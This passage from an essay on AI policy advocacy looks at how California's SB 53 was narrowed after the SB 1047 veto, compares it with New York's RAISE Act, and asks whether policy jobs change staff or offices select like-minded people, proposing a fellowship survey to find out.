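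Governor Newsom's published reasons for vetoing SB 1047 were a poor guide to what he would accept. He complained that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. Yet he signed SB 53, which kept the same computing threshold and reserved its fullest duties for even fewer companies. Someone who had read only the veto message might have drafted a broader bill and lost again. People who talked to his office probably knew better which duties mattered, and practitioners say they gain this kind of knowledge.

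Legislators also made SB 53 less ambitious shortly before the final vote by removing independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. The experts had also favoured outside checks on companies' claims. Nobody knows whether Newsom would have signed the bill with the audits included. His position could have changed over the previous year, since Congress had failed to block state AI laws and Anthropic had endorsed SB 53.

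New York provides some evidence that Wiener judged the limit correctly. Its legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, but Governor Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's law. Both governors faced heavy industry lobbying, and they signed roughly similar laws. This does not show that the limit was good for the public.

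People can narrow a bill and still keep broader options in mind. The idea of using outside auditors reappeared in Congress within a year, in the FRONTIER Act, so the people working on AI law had evidently not forgotten it when California dropped it. It would be more worrying if they had begun to describe SB 53 as all anyone had ever needed.

### Changed by the job or chosen for it

When the people in an office all dismiss the same options, the job may have changed them, or the office may have hired people who already thought that way. Thomson saw both in Washington. The officials in the effectiveness trap had learned on the job to keep quiet about their doubts. But the government had also driven out many of its best China specialists in the 1950s, and as the war grew it replaced pessimistic experts with loyal, energetic people who had never had such doubts, whom Thomson called "can-do guys".

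Cohn is the clearest case of someone changed by the work. Segerie also changed, but in a less worrying way. He came from technical research and at first found private advisory work slightly distasteful. He now defends it but also urges other groups to name the risks they leave out, so two years of meetings with officials have not stopped him from thinking about those risks. At ControlAI, selection probably matters more than change on the job, since few people would join unless they already believed in speaking bluntly. Green-Lowe's complaint about funders is also about selection, because he thinks they hire researchers who already prefer research.

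The two causes call for different remedies. If jobs change people, offices could limit how long staff stay or regularly send them out to talk to critics. If offices choose like-minded people, they would do better to recruit from more places, because shorter terms would only replace one like-minded group with another.

A fellowship could test whether the job or its own recruitment does more to narrow the options fellows consider. When people apply, it could ask them to list every policy they can think of for dealing with a particular AI risk, and to rate separately how good each one is and how likely it is to pass. A year later, it could ask the same questions of the fellows and of the finalists who did not get a place. If the fellows' lists shrank and the finalists' did not, the job would be the likely cause. If both groups' lists were already short when they applied, the fellowship should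 look at how it recruits. Fellows who now rated a policy less likely to pass, but could still explain why someone might want it, would probably have learned something about politics without forgetting the policy's merits.
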